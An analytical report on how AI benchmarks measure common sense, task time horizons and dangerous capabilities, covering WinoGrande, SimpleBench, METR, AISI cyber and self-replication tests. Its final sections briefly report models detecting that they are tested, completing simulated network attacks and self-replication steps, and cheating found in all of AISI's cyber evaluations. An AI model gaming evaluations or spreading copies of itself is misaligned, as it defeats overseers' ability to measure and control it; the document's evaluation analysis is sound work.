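A static test is best at showing transfer on the day it appears, because no developer has been able to practise for it and a good score has to come from skills the model learned elsewhere. After publication, the questions can enter training data. Even if they stay secret, developers can train on imitations or choose whichever version of a model scores highest. A later rise could come from broader ability or from practice, and the score alone doesn't show which. Random values like Roig's prevent a model from memorising answers, but a developer could still train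 on the published templates.

Replacing the test makes the results somewhat more informative, but it also breaks the long trend line that makes a dashboard useful. Publishers can partly preserve that trend line by running old models on each new test. Cognition did this for eight models when it replaced FrontierCode 1.1. Without those results, no one could tell that the scores of SWE-2 and Kimi K3 fell together.

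## Common sense

Common sense has no agreed definition. Researchers mostly use the term for knowledge and reasoning that nearly every adult has and rarely spells out, and the first AI Index listed it as a gap in 2017. It has at least four parts. The first is everyday physics, such as knowing that a large object won't fit into a small box. The second is working out what other people believe and want, even when they are mistaken. The third is knowing the background facts that speakers leave out because they expect everyone to know them. The fourth is noticing when a question is odd, for instance when it prompts a calculation irrelevant to the answer. A model could be good at one of these and bad at another, but most tests mix them and give a single score.

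### Winograd schemas

The best-known test of common sense uses ambiguous pronouns. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", any reader knows that "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed such pairs as a test for AI in 2011 and named them Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first such pair.

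The pairing defeats many simple strategies. A program that always picks the most recent noun gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong. Testers pick one sentence from each pair at random, so this program would average 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also excluded pairs that word association could solve. A sentence about a racecar and a school bus, one of which was going "so fast", would be too easy because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

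*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how much the schemas vary. The trophy schema requires everyday physics. In another, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader must decide which of them is "hurt" or, in the other version, "ungrateful". This requires some understanding of people and the knowledge that college is expensive, so the schema might not work in a country where college is nearly free. In a third, Alice tries to stop her daughter from "chatting" or, in the other version, "barking" at a party, and the reader must decide which of them is behaving strangely.

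At a 2016 contest based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, no program did much better than chance. By November 2019, the best score on the standard set of questions was 90.1%. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Ernest Davis, one of the challenge's creators, that it would attract clever tricks for one narrow task without solving the problem of understanding. The researcher Ed Hovy predicted that a smart graduate student could solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. He and his colleagues, two of whom had helped create the challenge, concluded that solving it does not show that a program has common-sense reasoning.

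### How WinoGrande filtered out shortcuts

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, suspected that the high scores came partly from accidental clues, so they built a much larger test and tried to remove the clues automatically. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, and other workers checked them. About 53,000 questions passed. The researchers used 6,000 of these to train a language model, RoBERTa, and put the other 47,000 through a filter:

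1. RoBERTa converts each question into a list of numbers.
2. Sixty-four very simple programs each learn from a random 10,000 questions to predict the right answer from those numbers alone.
3. For each question, the researchers calculate how often the programs that had not trained on it predicted its answer correctly.
4. They delete the 500 most predictable questions, counting only those that the programs got right at least 75% of the time.
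5. They repeat the process until fewer than 500 questions qualify.

Only 12,282 questions remained. One pair that was removed described a monkey that loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because it found "them" exciting (or dull). A program can solve both versions by matching the pleasant word to the toy the monkey liked. In a pair that was kept, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them has less (or more) time to get ready for school. Neither name is associated with "less", so the program has to work out who has more time.

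However, the filter deleted questions that were predictable from RoBERTa's numbers, whether because of an accidental clue or because RoBERTa had picked up the relevant common sense. WinoGrande was therefore bound to be hard for RoBERTa and similar models. The filter also sometimes deleted only one sentence of a pair, so about a third of the surviving questions have no twin and lack Levesque's protection against simple strategies.

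HellaSwag, also from 2019, tests whether a model can pick the most plausible of four endings to a description of an everyday scene. A language model wrote the wrong endings. Sakaguchi and colleagues warn that when test material is machine-written, a model may learn to recognise that instead of judging what is plausible.

People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and the best model in 2019 scored 79.1%. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. The original scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index sets WinoGrande's difficulty at zero. The index's equation makes no allowance for guessing, and it predicts that a model with zero capability would score 50%, the same as guessing on two-option questions. It predicts 91% for OpenAI's o1 and 93% for GPT-5, although the gap between their capabilities represents about eight months of progress at the average pace. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande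 as an example of a test that can no longer separate strong models.

### What a high score proves

The argument that models have acquired common sense has three premises: the benchmark questions require it, the benchmark design prevents shortcuts, and models score about as well as people.

The last of these is close to true. The questions do require common sense of people, who seem to use it without noticing, but a program may not need it, because it only has to choose between two nouns and can use any pattern that works.

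If programs beat the test without common sense, word association alone can't explain how. Sakaguchi and colleagues cite a finding that it revealed the answers to 13.5% of the original schemas. A program that solved only those and guessed the rest would score about 57%, far below 90%. Subtler patterns, like the one in the monkey question, could explain more of the score, and so could memorization, since the original schemas are on the web. Researchers also usually report WinoGrande scores on its validation questions, because the answers to the test questions are secret.

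Practice is a better explanation for the 2019 scores. The best methods scored 59.4% on WinoGrande after training on 2% of the practice questions and 79.1% after training on all of them, about 40,000. A person who needed thousands of practice questions to answer this kind of question would not seem to have much common sense. Training on the same questions also helped produce the 90.1% score on the original schemas. But GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples in the prompt. Practice is a weaker explanation for models like that, so critics have to rely more on memory or on patterns nobody has identified.

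Researchers could help settle the matter by changing a question's form while keeping the knowledge it requires. They could reword it, remove the answer options or ask for an explanation, as Charles Ortiz suggested in 2013. If a model has the ability, its score should hold up about as well as a person's, but if it relies on clues in the format, its score should fall further. People have to take the altered version too, because the change may make the question harder for everyone.

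### SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a newer test of common sense, with 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. In one sample from Hugging Face's *Simple Bench Public*, someone puts ice cubes into a frying pan over several minutes while an egg is cooking, and the question is how many whole cubes are left. The numbers make it look like a problem about averages, but ice melts in a hot pan. A model that does the sum may have learned that ice melts, but it fails to treat that fact as relevant.

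SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human average of 83.7% and a top model score of 81.9%, from Claude Fable. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists later scores above that human average, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% on 8 September.

Those scores are above the human average, but the human figure is imprecise. It comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, for a total of 225 answers. Chance in which questions they were asked would alone give a margin of error of about five points either way. The best models are therefore roughly level with these nine people, and showing that they are ahead would require a larger sample.

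There is also some evidence that models use shortcuts. In a February 2026 video, summarised in Video Highlight's *Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Downfall of Benchmarks*, the test's creator said that models can sometimes recognise a trick question from its answer options. Without the options, scores fell by 15 to 20 points. Guessing explains only a little of this drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.6% with six options per question. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 75.5% of the answers, and removing the options would lower its score by only about four points. The options evidently help in other ways, perhaps by letting a model rule out bad answers. People would probably lose points without them too, and newer models may lose fewer than older ones.

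The instructions may also help the model. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the standard prompt describes the model as one that always picks "the most realistic answer", which is a strong hint to think about the frying pan instead of the arithmetic. People asking for help in ordinary life would rarely give one, so SimpleBench probably measures knowledge of everyday physics and people better than it measures whether a model notices an odd question without a hint.

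### Whose false belief it is

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can separate what is true from what somebody believes. Some of its questions have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true.

The AI Index 2026 reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and that DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The higher figures are for true beliefs and the lower ones for the user's own false beliefs. The chapter's opening summary puts these figures next to a comparison between other people's false beliefs and the user's, so a reader could easily think they measure that difference. In that comparison, GPT-4o (May 2024) and later models, as a group, scored 95% on other people's false beliefs and 62.6% on the user's, according to Stanford HAI.

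The 95% score makes it hard to blame the lower one on a failure to understand false beliefs. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) raises another possibility, that models misread the task and answer whether X is true. This would fit the pattern fairly well, because developers want models to correct users' mistakes, and a model may be readier to correct the person it is talking to than someone who isn't there. Misreading the request would still be a failure, since a doctor's assistant has to record what a patient believes.

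Later results on false beliefs are much stronger. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a model has to state what one character thinks another believes, when the second character is wrong about a colour. Both colours appear in the text in random order, so copying the latest one doesn't work. Frontier models got every question right. Models trained only to continue text, and not to follow instructions, failed at every size tested, up to 32 billion parameters. But a perfect score on one type of question doesn't show that the skill is robust. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that earlier models often failed when researchers made minor changes to such stories.

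*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan and act to bring about beliefs in others, rather than only answer questions. Its statistics imply that GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the false-belief tasks, people on 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48%. This is better evidence of a usable ability than a multiple-choice score, and GPT-5 is already more than a year old. The wide gap between two models released within months of each other also suggests that the skill doesn't come automatically with general capability.

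### Common sense in a Slovenian dialect

The AI Index 2026 also reports that several leading models lost nearly half their accuracy on a Slovenian common-sense test when the questions were in a regional dialect. *Data-Augmentation-Based Dialectal Adaptation for LLMs* (2024) describes one such dataset, with 500 test questions in the Cerkno dialect, spoken around the town of Idrija. Each question gives a sentence and asks for its likely cause or effect.

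Causes and effects are the same in every dialect, so the drop in scores on the dialect questions probably shows that the models couldn't understand them. A sensible person who spoke no Slovenian would do just as badly. A fair check would be to translate the dialect questions into standard Slovenian and see whether the models' scores recover.

The reason for the model's poor advice may not matter much to a speaker of the dialect, because the advice is equally poor either way. Scores from English tests overstate the common sense that this user gets from the model. The Artificial Analysis index, for example, is mainly in English, so the problem would not show up in its headline figure.

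### Whether dashboards still track it

Dashboards have mostly stopped tracking common sense as a separate ability. None of the nine components of the Artificial Analysis index tests common sense, and none of the seven main headings in the AI Index's technical chapter is about it. Stanford HAI lists nine benchmarks or benchmark families that developers commonly use to report general capabilities. These cover academic knowledge, mathematics, software, abstract puzzles and customer service, but none is mainly about everyday situations. Epoch is a partial exception because it still publishes SimpleBench results.

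Developers and publishers had a good reason to drop the old tests, since WinoGrande can't show which of two leading models has more common sense. But the belief and dialect results are now the most prominent evidence in the AI Index, and both make models look weak. Readers who relied on them would probably underestimate how well current models handle everyday situations described in clear English. They could also overestimate how well models do in a dialect, or on trick questions that come without a warning, because the headline scores cover neither.

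## Reliability, effort and test ceilings

A headline score rarely comes with the conditions that produced it. The model may have had one attempt or several hundred, and some of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. METR's time horizon is more informative than most scores because it at least comes with a success rate.

### From human working time to a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. The original 170 tasks ranged from picking out a shell script from four files, which takes about three seconds, to software projects of up to 30 hours. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For the 21 tasks without human times, it used its researchers' estimates.

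AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure. It fits a separate curve for each agent:

predicted success = σ(β(log h − log t))

σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, t is the task's length in human time, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is h. When a task is exactly that long, log h − log t is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. Epoch infers how hard a benchmark is from the models' own scores, whereas METR bases difficulty on how long people take.

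### Half the time or four times in five

*tdko's Shortform* (2025) quotes METR figures that put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes for a 50% success rate, but only 25 minutes for 80%. GPT-5 is more than a year old, but the gap was about as wide for the models in METR's original paper, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The 50% figure therefore overstates how long a task someone could safely hand over, but not the pace of improvement, because both horizons doubled about every seven months.

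Many jobs need a success rate above 80%. If METR's curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons would imply a 99% horizon of about half a minute. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests a different curve, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. Given GPT-5's 50% horizon, that curve implies about two minutes at 99%, but it also implies 44 minutes at 80%, so it fits METR's figures less well. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

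A 50% success rate can also describe different patterns of failure. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last group, then with six attempts at each task it would solve about 66% of all the tasks at least once, compared with 98% if every attempt were an independent coin flip. Repeated attempts therefore help less than you would expect from the 50% rate alone, but the failures may be easier to predict, since a user could learn which tasks to avoid.

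### Whose working time it is

METR's human times come from people who are new to the project. In a small test on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a maintainer would need about 7 to 24 minutes for a task that takes a contractor two hours. The AI agents' results were in line with the contractors' times but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

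METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Agents did worse on tasks with messier features, such as limited resources or a changing environment, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the set. METR also reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is very large in practice. At 80% success, horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR didn't measure the longer horizons, so some of the gap may come from converting ECI scores into hours.

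Two statistical checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any one model's figure, although the scale is uneven. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

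*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

### When the tasks run out

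Long tasks are scarce. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others (METR, 2026). Within weeks, the effect was obvious in the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Its time horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR had first reported about 14.5 hours before correcting a mistake in its analysis, a small change compared with the interval.

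By June, METR's hardest tasks were no longer hard enough to measure the limits of the best models. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of them and could not find an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

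Kinniment and colleagues extended the scale in November by adding longer tasks, but they warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish work that takes a person about a week.

The update also included tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR is therefore short of hard tasks where success is easy to check, while the best models still have plenty of room to improve at judgement. A time horizon based only on checkable tasks can understate these models' ability in software and overstate it in less clearly defined work.

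### How hard the model was allowed to try

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, attempts and computing effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score on each benchmark, whatever the setting, because it wants the ECI to reflect the upper end of what a model can do. A model's best scores may come from different settings, so a user might not be able to get them all at once. Choosing the highest score also favours lucky results, as it does on Arena, and models tested at many settings.

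Other testers fix a budget, often in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when testers raise that budget. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. They allowed 5 million tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, where 64,000 is typical, and 10 million on FrontierMath, where 1 million is typical. A model could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

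Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and the command-line test TerminalBench kept rising well past the usual token budgets. Extra tokens helped less on some other benchmarks, but allowing resubmission raised scores on all of the main ones. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more consistently. A small fixed budget can therefore hide much of the progress between model generations.

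It can also put models in the wrong order, as Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. If one model scored 50% at any budget, and another scored 45% at a small budget and 70% at a large one, a small-budget leaderboard would rank the first model higher. That order suits someone who needs a quick answer but not someone who can wait.

Large-budget scores are a weaker guide to real use when the model learns whether each answer is right, because users can't always provide that feedback. A programmer often can by running automatic tests, but a patient who asks for a diagnosis can't. McFadyen and colleagues also used only 12 FrontierMath problems and no more than 100 tasks from each of the other main benchmarks, so their scores aren't directly comparable with published ones.

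More effort doesn't always help either. *FutureSim* (2026) describes a test in which agents forecast world events. GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort increased, but the highest setting was no better than the one below it. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher with the cheaper of two harnesses. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets, which would show where extra effort raises scores and where it stops helping.

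### Wrong answers in the answer key

Mistakes in a test can lower its ceiling. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers and 40% of those in Tier 4, the hardest. A model that solved every valid problem would therefore have scored only about 57% on the easier tiers and 60% on Tier 4. Epoch AI corrects for this in the ECI by rescaling the scores, so a raw 40% on the easier tiers counts as 40 ÷ 57, or about 70%.

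The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved (QbitAI, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). The later score is on the revised version, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But correcting the first score for errors would raise it only to about 8%, so the tier still went from very hard to saturated in fourteen months.

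GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also contains invalid questions, though the share may be far lower than the AI Index's figure of up to 42%. Even a low error rate matters once models approach a perfect score, because errors in the test may then account for most of the answers marked wrong. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 97%, and a model that scores 99% has probably seen the answers before.

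Both problems seem to have affected SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A score alone doesn't show which effect is larger. In April 2026, the AI Index featured the rise in scores to nearly 100% of the human baseline, and Epoch still includes the benchmark in the ECI.

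### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure saturation across 60 text benchmarks. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the test can't reliably separate the leading models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

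That count depends a good deal on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty. They treat each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions, to keep very large tests from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 93%. Treated as having 20 questions, the test gets a saturation index of 0.93, which counts as very high. With all 400 questions, the index is 0.24, which counts as low. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are saturated.

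Akhtar and colleagues also found that keeping test questions private made little difference to saturation, which is plausible if models really are improving. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the finding is tentative.

Retiring a saturated test makes sense for comparing the leading models, but it can leave other models without leaders' scores to compare against. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Indian models have their strongest results on MMLU, an exam in many subjects, and MATH-500, a mathematics test. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on either. Readers can't tell how far behind the Indian models are on those tests, or whether a developer left out a score because the test was too easy.

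A benchmark with an answer key generally includes only problems that someone has already solved, but models have now solved open ones. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s, on 23 November 2026. Even a perfect score on FrontierMath could not have shown that a model could do this. However, a proof doesn't show how often a model succeeds, and companies can announce the open problems their models solve without listing the ones they failed on.

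### Old models and unreleased ones

Some scores are out of date by the time they are published. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November, so the whole rise could fall between two editions of an annual report. In April 2026, the AI Index published figures on GPT-4o and false beliefs, although the model dates from May 2024.

Academic research has a similar delay. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models. In the 12,668 where the comparison was possible, the median gap between the models tested and the best one publicly available at the time was 10.45 ECI points, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. Some of it came from testing smaller, cheaper versions when a stronger model from the same family was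 available.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers usually had to estimate the date of the tests, which only 18.4% of the full texts gave. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be unusually careful, so the typical gap could well be larger.

The lag matters most when a paper generalises. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a whole. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclose whether reasoning was on or off. A reader could easily mistake the failure of a small model with reasoning turned off for a limit of the whole technology. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests with newer models, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change.

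Dashboards also mostly leave out models that developers haven't released. METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, so its chart lags behind what the laboratories have. This makes little difference to customers, who can't use unreleased models, but it matters more to anyone judging how much AI is speeding up research inside the laboratories, where staff may have stronger models months before the public does.

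Outside evaluators can see some of this information without being able to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still list the kinds of evidence that were redacted. METR's graph also seems to include unnamed models next to public ones, judging from the forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). A dashboard could likewise publish index scores for unnamed, unreleased models, which would show how far ahead they were without identifying them.

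### Costa's audit of the public record

To work out how capability grows with training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, forecasters need measures of both for the same models. Costa collected public records on 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Training compute was available for 43 of them and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven had both. Developers had disclosed enough to estimate compute for all 35 open-weight models, but none of these had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had no compute estimate. Adding more models with the same gaps in their records would therefore hardly help.

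Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive measurements, or 73.2%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. These measurements share tasks and scoring methods, so a flaw in METR's tasks could affect all of them. But this is one author's selected sample. Costa chose the systems partly to try to link compute to capability, and a sample selected for another purpose might rely much less on METR.

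The audit also examined the change from version 1.0 of METR's time horizon to version 1.1, which has a larger set of tasks. Across seven models, the logarithm of the new horizon rose by about 1.2 for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the old one, so a tenfold gap between two models in version 1.0 would become about a sixteenfold gap in version 1.1. The range is wide, from just over tenfold to about twenty-five-fold, and Costa estimates that it would take about 31 models to measure the relationship to within 10%.

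This doesn't contradict ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times are robust, because that analysis varied the human times but not the choice of tasks. METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It hasn't measured models from before 2023 on the new version, so any trend line from GPT-2 to the present has to join results from two scales.

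## Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Dashboards mostly score useful work, where a slightly better model is slightly more useful. With dangerous capabilities, several improvements may not affect anyone's safety, and the next may let people carry out an attack they couldn't have carried out before.

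*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues for testing models for dangerous capabilities. The researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and nonprofits. By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A few tests already existed; for example, the team that later became METR had examined GPT-4 and Claude for signs that they could spread copies of themselves.

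Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, spreading copies of itself, and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to detect whether someone is testing it. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or it acts against its developers' intentions. The model doesn't need all the abilities itself, because a user can supply some or pay other people to.

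### Why an average can miss the danger

In July 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One of their tests, ExploitBench, covers 41 known flaws in a browser component and gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, all of it partial credit for earlier stages. It never reached the most severe stage, which the best models reached for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

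An average can also understate what a model can do. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker would probably do worse, since the simulated network had no defenders and failed attempts set off no alarms.

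The danger also depends on who is using the model and what stops them from causing harm. A novice may benefit from help that an experienced virologist doesn't need. Two models with similar abilities can also have very different safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the testers set.

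A composite index averages over all of this again. If the ECI were a simple average of its 59 tests, a model that went from 0% to 100% on one of them would gain only 1.7 points.

Thresholds are useful because a company must decide whether to release a model and a government must decide whether to act, even though real risks rarely begin at a precise point. Shevlane and colleagues wanted tests with a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could see when a model was approaching a threshold.

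### What the public dashboards include

The main dashboards have some coverage of cybersecurity and AI research, and almost none of biological weapons.

| Dashboard | Cyber-offence | Biological weapons | Acting without help | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index 2026, technical chapter | Cybench | None | General agent tests | MLE-bench |
| ECI, 59 components | Cybench, ExploitBench | None | Several agent tests, METR time horizons | PostTrainBench |
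| Artificial Analysis index, 9 components | None | None | Office, coding and science tasks | None |
| METR time horizon | Part of the task set | None | The main subject | Part of the task set |

Judging by their names and descriptions, none of these components tests whether a model can copy itself to other computers. Some of the general science tests include biology questions, but these are academic.

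Cybench consists of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%, the steepest improvement in the AI Index's section on agents. The test is now close to saturated. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from about 17% to 64.4%, which leaves more room for improvement. However, competitions are more clearly defined than research.

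Epoch AI includes Cybench and the harder ExploitBench in the ECI, along with PostTrainBench, in which agents try to improve a language model by training it further. Artificial Analysis has no component for cyber-offence or biological hazards. Its coding tests require some of the same skills as hacking, but a reader can't tell from the total score whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.

These dashboards also leave out specialised biological tools because they rank general-purpose models. Fattahi (2026), summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reports that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse.

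Many other results are public but scattered. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had first given only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Epoch took some scores from system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, and read others off AISI's charts. For one benchmark, CyScenarioBench, it had to combine documents from several companies. Scores ranged from 0% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark to 36.7% for Mythos 5, with Mythos Preview at 29.2%. Someone who read only Google's document would not have learned how much higher other models scored.

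Some abilities had no adequate public test. Most of Epoch's benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a flaw, and Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations had disclosed. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's partners. Bogaart and colleagues describe the increase as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale.

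But Anthropic had also offered those partners up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited program that AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The disclosures therefore show that companies found more flaws, but not how much better the model was at finding them.

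### What governments and companies measure

AISI has the broadest public set of results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
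| Eleven simplified self-replication tests | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |

The biology figure is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so a score 60% higher is about 61%. The self-replication tests are simpler than real self-replication, and models did worst on the later stages, which involve getting a copy running on another computer and keeping it there. AISI considered the models unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory at the time.

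AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) uses METR's method to estimate the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends.

AISI is running out of tasks hard enough to measure new models, much as METR did. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI imposes this limit to keep results comparable over time. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A later version of Mythos Preview also completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, the first in six of ten attempts and the second, which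 no model had completed before, in three of ten.

According to The Decoder, a separate study by Lyptus Research found that time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. These results also depend on the token budget. Raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million increased one model's time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Cheating can also inflate scores, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

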